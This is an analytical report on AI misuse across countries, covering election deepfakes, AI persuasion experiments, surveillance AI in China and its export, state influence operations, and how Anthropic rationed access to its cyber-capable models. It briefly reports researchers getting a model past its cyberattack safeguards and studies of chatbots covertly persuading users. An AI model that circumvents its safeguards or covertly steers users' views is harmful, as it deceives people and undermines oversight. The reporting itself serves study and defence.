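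The recording probably didn't decide the election. Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. If 100,000 people heard the recording and it moved one in ten of them from Šimečka to Fico, the gap would have changed by only 20,000 votes. The audience may have been larger, since several prominent politicians shared the fake and nobody can count listeners on encrypted messaging apps. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording energised disenchanted voters, but says this is speculative. An exit poll had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik think the gap between the poll and the result is more likely to have come from distrustful Fico supporters refusing to talk to the pollsters than from a late swing.

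Romania had a much bigger crisis without a famous deepfake. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Romania's intelligence services then described a co-ordinated TikTok campaign for him that relied on networks of accounts and paid influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the run-off. AI-made content was not central to the case, and nobody showed how many votes the campaign won him.

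In Romania, low trust probably made the official response more damaging. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 only 25% of Romanians tended to trust their parliament, compared with 67% of Danes. A Georgescu voter who already thought the system was rigged could take the court's annulment of the election as proof, even if the court was right. But Georgescu's side still lost the repeat election in May 2025, when the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, beat the hard-right candidate George Simion with about 54% of the vote.

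Ireland is one of Humprecht and colleagues' resilient countries, and forgers there exploited trust in the public broadcaster, RTÉ. Days before the presidential election of October 2025, a deepfake on Facebook imitated an RTÉ bulletin and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly condemned the video, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. Public trust made RTÉ worth imitating, but RTÉ could also tell much of the country that the bulletin was false. Connolly was so far ahead in the polls that only an extraordinarily effective fake could have changed the result.

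In Moldova, where trust in political institutions is low, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that paid people to post pro-Russian messages before the September 2025 parliamentary election. The organisers encouraged participants to use ChatGPT. The authorities had warned of Russian interference for months, and the governing pro-European party won just over half the vote. Nobody has shown how many votes the posts changed. The party might have won by more without them, so its win doesn't prove that the posts failed.

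### When a politician calls real evidence fake

Deepfakes can also help a politician who has done something wrong, because he can claim that a genuine recording is AI-made. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had made offensive remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

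Against written reports, the two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In one experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remarks, compared with about 35% of those who saw either version. Against video, the tactic had a clear effect in only one of four tests.

Falsely calling something misinformation may not help a politician much more than simply denying it. The misinformation claim produced slightly more support (0.06 standard deviations), but chance could easily explain the difference. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap and common. People who now see such videos every week may more readily believe that a real video is fake, which would make the tactic more useful to politicians.

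These experiments can't show whether the tactic works better where people distrust the media and courts, because they took place in one country where trust in the media was already low. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no reply said they trusted the media. Schiff and colleagues did compare supporters of different parties, and found that blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one. If the opposing party's supporters distrust the politician, the tactic can work on people who have little faith in him, though less well.

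A case from Sudan suggests that claiming a real recording is AI-made can also fail almost completely in a distrustful country. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol declared that a leaked recording of him was AI-made, although investigations found it authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and only 1.9% believed it. Many said that AI could not yet produce the inside jokes and overlapping voices in the recording, and others pointed to Ardol's reputation.

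Ardol's problem was that people distrusted him too. The tactic should work best when people trust the politician more than they trust his accusers. In a country with discredited newspapers, a popular leader is in a much stronger position to use it than an unpopular one. Average trust in institutions therefore matters less than the gap between trust in the politician and trust in whoever publishes the evidence.

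Courts and fact-checkers matter because they can settle whether a recording is real. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a politician gained little by claiming misinformation (0.08 standard deviations), and the gain almost disappeared when participants also read a fact-check that rejected the claim. A fact-check can do that only if people believe the fact-checker. Where the public thinks judges and journalists work for one side, an expert report on the recording may convince only those who already thought it was real.

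Distrust can also hurt a politician who has real evidence on his side. In Gabon, where the public had reason to doubt what the government showed it, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to prompt an attempted coup.

### Has AI added much to older disinformation?

Sceptics can point out that disinformation succeeded without AI. Mohamed reports that most of it in Sudan consisted of false text or material taken out of context. In Slovakia, websites had been spreading pro-Russian stories since at least 2010. And if readers in Spain and Britain trust a false story equally whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it, AI has made the story cheaper to produce without making it more convincing.

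The sceptics are mostly right about false stories aimed at a mass audience. Writing was never expensive, and a propagandist who can produce a thousand times as many articles still has to find people to read them. Voice cloning adds more than text generation does, because a forger could not easily have faked a recording of Šimečka before.

AI makes the biggest difference in one-to-one conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, three of them on British policy issues, with 6,923 people. AI models moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues beforehand. The models' main advantage was the number of factual claims they could fit into a conversation, about 37 on average. Models limited to human typing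 speed and message length did no better than the debaters.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had misled them. That is a good reason to expect such conversations to work for disinformation too. They would also be cheap compared with human canvassing. At the £140 an hour that the researchers paid professional canvassers, 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £3.3 million in wages. However, most of the effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the team surveyed again after a median of ten months.

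Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 characteristics of the participants changed AI's lead over human persuaders. Only people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue did. The lead was 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge and 5.4 among those with more. This hints that well-informed citizens may be a better defence than trusting ones, but the finding concerns AI's lead over humans, not the full effect of talking to AI.

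Chatbots also persuade people more by arguing openly than by slipping arguments into everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, its arguments had shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

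The hidden arguments mostly failed because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard the chatbot mention basic income, and the researchers had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise the share to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of an open argument. This suggests that a passing remark is much weaker than an open argument, even when people hear it.

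Low public trust could make AI-made disinformation more damaging by leading people to ask chatbots instead of newspapers or officials. Romanians trust their parliament far less than Danes do, but Lucau and colleagues report that Romanians trust AI slightly more than Danes do (4.1 compared with 3.8 on a seven-point scale). A foreign chatbot might persuade them as well as a local one, since *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's perceived national origin didn't affect how well it persuaded people. If Romanians who no longer trust newspapers and officials take their political questions to a chatbot, they will start the kind of conversations that Velez and colleagues had to encourage. Whoever controls the chatbot could then influence Romanians more than Danes.

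The claim that low public trust makes AI-made disinformation more damaging remains a guess, because the main persuasion experiments took place in Britain and the United States. The American result gives some reason to doubt it. Humprecht and colleagues consider the United States the most vulnerable to disinformation of the 18 democracies they studied, partly because Americans have so little trust in the news, yet eight weeks of hidden persuasion there barely changed anyone's mind.

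## What happens when a capable state is itself the misuser?

The records that help a capable state trace a fraudster can also help it trace a dissident. Whether a government uses AI against its own people depends on its capacity and on the constraints it faces: courts that can overrule ministers, elections that can remove them, a free press, and civil society groups that can sue or protest.

Surveillance can be legitimate, as when police use facial recognition to find a kidnapper. It becomes misuse when they use the same cameras to identify people at a peaceful march and then arrest them at home, because they are then using AI to harm others.

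### Four combinations

A state's capacity and the constraints on its power can vary independently, and each combination seems to make a different kind of misuse more likely. Deciding which combination a country fits takes judgement, and one example can't prove a general pattern.

| | Stronger constraints | Weaker constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher capacity** | Israel: extending an existing system to a new purpose | China: monitoring whole populations |
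| **Lower capacity** | Ghana: unsupervised local abuse, and cameras that a later government inherits | Myanmar: tracking known opponents, with force against everyone else |

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used phone-tracking technology developed for counterterrorism to find people who might have caught the virus. After opponents sued, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government needed a specific law to continue. Legal limits like this give less protection to people who can't vote. According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Politics of AI Surveillance*, the United States watches its Mexican border with technology that Israel has used in the occupied West Bank. Most of the people being watched in either place can't vote out the government watching them.

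*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authorities in China's Xinjiang region combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur minority. Few other states could run such a system, and no Chinese court or newspaper can stop it.

Ghana is installing facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei in Accra, in regional capitals and at ports of entry, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*. Ghanaians voted out their governing party in 2024, so a president who used the cameras against the opposition would risk being voted out too, but a local officer who used them to follow a journalist might never be noticed. If a less constrained government takes over, it will inherit the cameras.

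Myanmar's military rulers face few legal constraints but don't control much of the country. Facial recognition can help them find a known activist in a city they hold, but it does little in territory they have lost, where they rely on soldiers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compared Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas one level below provinces. The study took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. It also identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition AI, out of almost three million government contracts. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

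A one standard deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture led its public security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition AI in the next quarter.

This makes it hard to tell whether the AI works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so prefectures with more AI could have more protests even if the AI prevented many. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police force can choose. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, such as thunder, rain and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted local unrest on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The team then tested whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI. The main estimates were:

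*unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × (weather × AI) + other factors*

All three quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages. As with skills and the rule of law in Cho's model, the interaction term lets the effect of weather depend on the amount of AI. The effect of weather is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of AI and 0.69, a quarter lower, in a prefecture one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

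Several checks support the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest (−0.04, compared with −0.23), so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern local government. Past unrest also didn't change the effect of weather. However, the main estimate is only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the model, and the gap between −0.23 and −0.04 could be due to chance.

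The study also shows that AI dampens surges of unrest, but not that it reduces unrest overall. In average weather, predicted unrest is almost the same with more AI as with less (a coefficient of −0.01). That comparison isn't a fair test, because places with more unrest bought more AI, but the study has no better estimate of the total effect.

Better surveillance might also help officials keep protests out of the news, in which case recorded unrest would fall more than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for more and less politically sensitive events, which makes this explanation less likely.

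Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded rising public dissent even as the state has tightened digital control. Surveillance may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others. Beraja and colleagues themselves say China's political stability doesn't depend mainly on AI.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied it. Firms produced about 49% more software, including software for ordinary businesses, within two years of their first public security contract after local unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

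### Who buys surveillance AI?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

The study is known for finding that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but that is relative to their imports of other advanced products. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made more surveillance AI deals, averaging 18.2 each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy any other advanced product from a given country, but only 0.5 points less likely to buy surveillance AI.

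The timing of surveillance AI purchases by autocracies and weak democracies is suspicious. Their chance of buying it from China rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. China was also about 22 percentage points more likely to sell the technology to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, while American exports did not clearly favor either group.

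Elections also got worse in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues measured this with an index that covers media bias, harassment of the opposition and similar problems. Mature democracies that bought the technology showed no clear decline. That fits the idea that constraints change what the technology does, but the team doesn't claim that the AI caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to crush the opposition may buy cameras and rig elections as parts of one plan. Elections also seemed to get worse where similar governments bought American systems, though that estimate is less certain. The buyer's intentions may therefore matter more than the seller's nationality.

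Only one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time.

These data end in 2021. More recently, the Institute of Development Studies, a British research organisation, found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance systems for public spaces, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria accounts for more than $470 million of that, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The researchers told the South China Morning Post that where legal oversight was lacking, governments often used systems sold for public safety to target opponents and activists. The spending figures don't measure how much repression the systems added.

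### The World Bank's argument about power

The *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI is more likely to strengthen authoritarian rule where institutions are weak and civic life is restricted. Surveillance used to be expensive, which limited how many people a government could watch. AI removes much of that limit, so people depend more on legal and political protection. Where judges aren't independent and activists can't operate freely, little else prevents misuse. A government can also buy a system for a legitimate purpose and redirect it later, as Israel did with phone tracking, and in some countries no court would be willing to object.

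The Bank thinks the opposite is also possible. In Ukraine, the local branch of Transparency International uses machine learning to flag suspicious public contracts and has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017. AI helps here because campaigners can get the contract data and pass their findings to regulators, so the same software would achieve little in a country that kept its contracts secret.

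Much of the Bank's evidence shows how common the tools are. At least 75 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019, and at least 16 had used generative AI to influence public debate by 2023. The Bank acknowledges that both numbers are probably higher now. It also reports that 73% of developing countries have data protection laws, compared with 98% of advanced economies, and that poorer countries rarely enforce theirs. None of this evidence shows whether AI does more political damage where protection is weaker.

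The Bank acknowledges some of the gaps in the evidence. It calls the extent of self-censorship that surveillance causes in poorer countries "an empirical question". It also says researchers haven't fully established whether algorithmically selected content changes people's political attitudes.

In a passage about autocracies and weak democracies that import surveillance technology, the Bank says that the technology suppresses unrest once governments deploy it. The best estimate of that effect comes from inside China, where every prefecture has the same national political system, which rules out testing whether the effect varies with national constraints on government. The trade study covers many political systems but didn't measure whether imported AI reduced protest. The Bank's argument is plausible, but it combines findings from the two studies.

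A better test would follow cities in several countries before and after they install the same facial recognition system, and compare them with cities still waiting for it. If the Bank is right, arrests of peaceful protesters should rise more where courts are weaker. Researchers would need arrest records from lawyers or human rights groups as well as the police, because an unconstrained police force can choose which arrests to record.

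### Can a weak state buy what it never built?

Carrozza and colleagues argue that low state capacity may no longer protect a government's opponents if the government can buy surveillance as a finished product. China built its system over decades, but another government can now order cameras, software and a control room as a package. The researchers therefore expect AI to matter less in established autocracies than in countries that are becoming autocratic.

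Beraja and colleagues provide some support, finding that countries with no AI investment of their own imported more surveillance AI from China. In the few deals with a published price, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, which even a fairly poor government can afford.

But a package doesn't include everything that makes surveillance work in China. The ruling party also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that know the residents. After Chinese police departments bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers overall and a larger share of desk staff, presumably because someone has to act on the system's alerts. Facial recognition also can't identify people if the government has no photograph of them, and in some poor countries many people have no identity document.

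Finding unknown opponents is harder still because they are so rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99% accurate and looks for the one person in 10,000 who is a real threat to the government. In a city of one million, it would find 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 100 of the people it flagged would be a threat. Stricter settings would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real opponents, so better software can't remove the problem entirely.

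Wrongly flagging innocent people is less of a problem for a government that doesn't mind harming them. If 10,000 people are wrongly flagged in a country with strong constraints on the government, they can sue, complain to newspapers or vote against it. Where those constraints are weak, the police can question all of them, and the resulting fear may even suit the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, however, that such mistakes build up anger. They point to China's COVID-19 health codes, which decided who could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from protesting about frozen savings. Larger protests against the COVID-19 restrictions broke out across the country that November.

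A purchased surveillance system is far better at following people the government already knows than at screening the whole population. To track 500 journalists and opposition organisers, the police need 500 photographs and a few analysts. Weak states can therefore buy the capacity for targeted repression much more easily than the capacity for mass control, and targeted repression could be enough to cripple a small opposition movement.

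AI surveillance may not be enough to stop a large uprising. Iran used AI cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code, yet many kept defying it. When millions of people joined an uprising in January 2026, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### Operations aimed abroad

Constraints on one country's government don't protect its residents from other governments. ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on civil society law, uses the term "digital transnational repression" for governments' use of technology to monitor, threaten or silence people across borders, especially exiles. A Chinese dissident in Canada can rely on Canadian courts, but those courts can't order police in China to stop harassing her online.

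AI developers' reports on accounts they have closed give a partial view of such operations. In February 2026, OpenAI described what it called China's "cyber special operations" after banning a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT had refused the user's request for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's human rights record, according to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*.

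The user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about other operations, which revealed a much larger effort to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". The effort included running thousands of fake accounts and reporting dissidents' real accounts to social media companies, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026).

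Running thousands of accounts takes staff, budgets and managers who read status reports, so it depends on high state capacity in a way that a poor state's purchase of cameras does not. AI can cut the cost of writing and translating the posts, but somebody still has to choose the targets. The reports also suggest that refusing one request does little to stop such an organisation, because it can switch to a Chinese model or write the posts by hand.

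In June 2025, OpenAI described covert influence attempts potentially linked to Russia and Iran. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group had used ChatGPT to produce posts opposing new American data centres and posts aimed at Chinese people living overseas.

OpenAI has a stake in that case because it needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. Americans had plenty of objections of their own. The World Bank cites a count of at least 48 American data centre projects blocked or delayed in 2025 amid local opposition. The accounts may well have been Chinese, but their existence doesn't show they changed anyone's mind.

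The reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is among governments, as they are for scam gangs, because they miss anyone who uses another company's model or an open-weight one. Because they cover banned accounts, they would probably also miss a legal government contract to analyse personal data that agencies have bought. Modern Diplomacy reports that the FBI admitted in March 2026 that US federal agencies were buying such data, which can let them avoid asking a judge for a warrant.

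### When people trust the government that misuses AI

The trust that leads a fraud victim to call the police can harm people when the police themselves misuse AI. It may lead people to accept cameras, hand over personal data and dismiss journalists' accusations. It may also draw them to a chatbot the government can steer, as the survey on DeepSeek tentatively suggests.

There is a little evidence that people accept surveillance. In ADF Magazine's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans’ Freedoms* (2026), an expert calls the cameras highly invasive but says the public seems to accept them. The magazine belongs to the US military's Africa Command, which has reason to criticise Chinese technology, but public acceptance doesn't support that criticism. People may accept cameras because they fear crime, or because nobody asked them.

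Trust can delay the discovery of misuse even in a democracy. That may have happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, if people assumed that a competent tax authority had good reasons for accusing families. But the Netherlands had judges, journalists and members of parliament who could eventually expose the misuse. Where such checks on the state are weak, trust can delay discovery indefinitely.

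Surveys may also overstate trust. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people under surveillance often feign loyalty, so a survey can record high trust when people are mostly afraid. Facial recognition could then raise measured trust while real trust falls. Carrozza and colleagues suspect that surveillance erodes real trust, and they cite research in which people with less trust were more likely to protest. If they are right, surveillance may eventually cause some of the protests it was meant to prevent.

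Researchers can partly separate trust from fear with a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Half the participants see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I trust the local police". If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people trust the police. If 85% say they trust the police when asked directly, about 25 percentage points of that is probably feigned. Researchers could repeat the experiment before and after a city installs facial recognition, to see whether the cameras change people's trust in the police or just their willingness to criticise them.

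## How do developers decide which countries get which models?

A government that buys surveillance cameras from abroad could also subscribe to a leading AI model, unless the developer refuses to serve it. Developers exclude whole countries mostly because of law, international rivalry or commercial caution, and seldom consider how well a country could cope with misuse.

### Country lists and ownership bans

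Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of countries where people may use their products, and both lists leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American sanctions largely explain the absence of Iran and North Korea. With China, the companies worry more about security and about rivals copying their models. Chinese rules also bar foreign chatbots that the government hasn't approved.

A developer may offer its models in a country whose government faces few constraints at home. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes the United Arab Emirates for both its chatbot and its commercial service, as the technology site tbreak notes, although Emiratis can't vote their rulers out.

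In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries from using Claude, its AI model, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore therefore can't use Claude, though a locally owned one can. Anthropic said it feared that governments such as China's could force these companies to hand over data or help their intelligence services. This concern is geopolitical, so the rule applies regardless of how good Singapore's police are.

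### Who received Claude Mythos first?

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

The first group had about 50 members, most of them American. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, names Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase among them. Anthropic promised the members up to $100 million in usage credits. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, but Retail Banker International reports that Bank of America took part from the start and that other American banks soon had access.

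Banks and payment companies elsewhere also wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 16 April, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get it "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked for access to test their own systems. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access, to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that European banks might get it within days or weeks, according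 to The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).

Most of Europe waited longer. In mid-May, Schaefer reported that European banks, software companies and governments still couldn't test their defences against Mythos. Semafor relays reports that three Japanese banks did receive access, after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

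The US government had a large say in who got access to Mythos. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that talks with the government continued, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to ask for access. Quartz cites earlier reporting that Anthropic wanted American clearance before giving any foreign government access. Anthropic seems to have wanted this because of political pressure and shared security concerns, since the first known legal order came only in June.

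A few days after the visit, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic didn't name them, so the record of who received early access is incomplete.

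| Type of organisation | Known or reported early access |
|---|---|
| Banks | JPMorgan and Bank of America from the start, then other American banks; three Japanese banks in May |
| Governments and public bodies | ENISA, NATO and the Australian government in June |
| Utilities and phone companies | Power, water and communications firms from June, nearly all unnamed; BT was the first British firm to join publicly |

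SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the NATO report. Australia's signals intelligence agency told Information Age that the expansion covered both the Australian government and private companies. The British example comes from Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026). A few Indian organisations also got access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, but it's not known whether the payment companies were among them.

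### What the choice of countries depended on

Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the Financial Times' list of countries in the June expansion: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. All except India are rich, and most are American allies.

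The list omits Denmark and Singapore, which are well governed, and Brazil and Indonesia, which each have more than 200 million people, so neither good government nor population can have been the main criterion. The list may be incomplete, though, and it fits two other explanations equally well. The US government may have been more willing to approve allies, or Anthropic may have looked for organisations whose software much of the world uses, and many of those are in rich countries.

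Anthropic says its criterion is the damage a successful attack would cause. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Only about 16 countries have that many people. An electricity company that serves only Ghana or Costa Rica could never reach that figure, even if an attack on it blacked out the whole country. The estimate covers people across the world and gives no extra weight to a country that would take weeks to recover.

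New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they received the model. This is sensible because a stolen password could give a criminal access to Mythos, but it favours organisations that already have good security. A ministry with old keys and no security team needs help, but those same weaknesses would probably make it fail the check.

Countries outside the programme were supposed to benefit indirectly, because repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. FinDev Gateway (2026), a website about financial services for poor people, doubted that this protection would reach small lenders and mobile-money operators. It expected models like Mythos to leave developing countries further behind in dealing with cyber risks.

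### Three weeks of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

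Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set them strictly enough that they also block many harmless requests, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. General users have the same safeguards in every country Anthropic serves, which makes Fable 5 a uniform release within those countries.

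Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

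The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could try to repeat the test. The government's reasoning is harder to check because, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it has not published the order.

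American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed its release to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

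The controls were based on law and national security and treated all foreigners alike, so a hospital in Denmark would have lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as a scam gang in Myanmar.

### Applying for access

Since the summer, Anthropic has relied more on applications and less on invitations. Its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted organisations through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

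Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a passport or another government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. An organisation can have up to 75 approved users and must show evidence of its security work.
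- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

The programme's published conditions don't mention any country, but some are easier to meet in rich countries. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A capable team in Malawi may lack the certificates. The first tier is much more open, although applicants still need a paid plan and some basic security controls.

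Because the US government has a role in the top tier, another country's central bank may have to describe its work to the US government if it wants to test its own payment system. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have had the extra option of using Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's separate cloud for government customers, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

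Anthropic also offers some of the model's benefits without direct access to it. In August, it began letting business customers have Mythos scan their code, according to its announcement *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack. In the same announcement, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Those fixes help people in countries that no developer has vetted, if someone there installs the updates.

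OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. It also has individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. The two developers differed most clearly in how they treated Europe that spring. While the EU was still asking for Mythos, OpenAI said it would give the EU access to its latest model. George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and member states to offer support (Payment Expert, 2026). Europe needed better defences, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer its model where a rival's was unavailable.

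| Rule | What it mainly rests on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Country lists | Law, geopolitics and commerce | The developer, within sanctions law |
| Ownership ban | Geopolitics | Anthropic |
| Project Glasswing | Harm from attacks on widely used systems | Anthropic, under pressure from Washington |
| June 2026 export controls | Law, on national security grounds | The US government |
| Verified access | The applicant's identity, work and security | The developer, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier |

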